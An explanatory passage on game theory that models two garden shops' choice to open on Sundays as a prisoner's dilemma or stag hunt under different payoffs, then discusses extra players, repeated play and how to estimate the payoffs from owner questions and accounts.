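| Sunday opening only moves sales between the shops | 1,150 | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| New customers also bring each open shop £200 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 700 | Both open, and both are better off |
| Customers resent a shop that opens alone, costing it £200 | 950 | 1,000 | 850 | 700 | Stag hunt |
| Each owner values a free Sunday at £200 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 850 | 900 | Both close |

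There may be more than two players. If a supermarket outside the town also sells plants on Sundays, it might take £200 from each garden shop when both are closed. In the first row, R would then fall to £800, less than P, so the owners would no longer want to close together. The shops' staff and customers are affected too, though they don't decide the opening hours.

The owners also choose again every week, and each can see whether the other is open. With the payoffs in the first row, the grim-trigger threshold is 150/300, or 1/2, so two owners who expect to stay in business could easily keep both shops closed. If they open anyway, they may not trust each other, or their payoffs may differ from those in the first row.

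Seeing both shops open is therefore weak evidence, since it fits any of the first three rows. We would learn more by asking each owner three questions. Would you open if you knew the other shop would close? Would you open if you knew it would open? Would you rather have both shops closed than both open? If an owner answers yes to all three, they rank T above R, P above S, and R above P.

People can misjudge their own profits, so a researcher should also check the accounts. Weeks when one shop closed for repairs give a rough estimate of T and S, and weeks before Sunday opening began give a rough estimate of R. If each shop earned more when both were open than when both were closed, the shops are not in a prisoner's dilemma in terms of profit, and a law that closed them on Sundays would leave both owners poorer.
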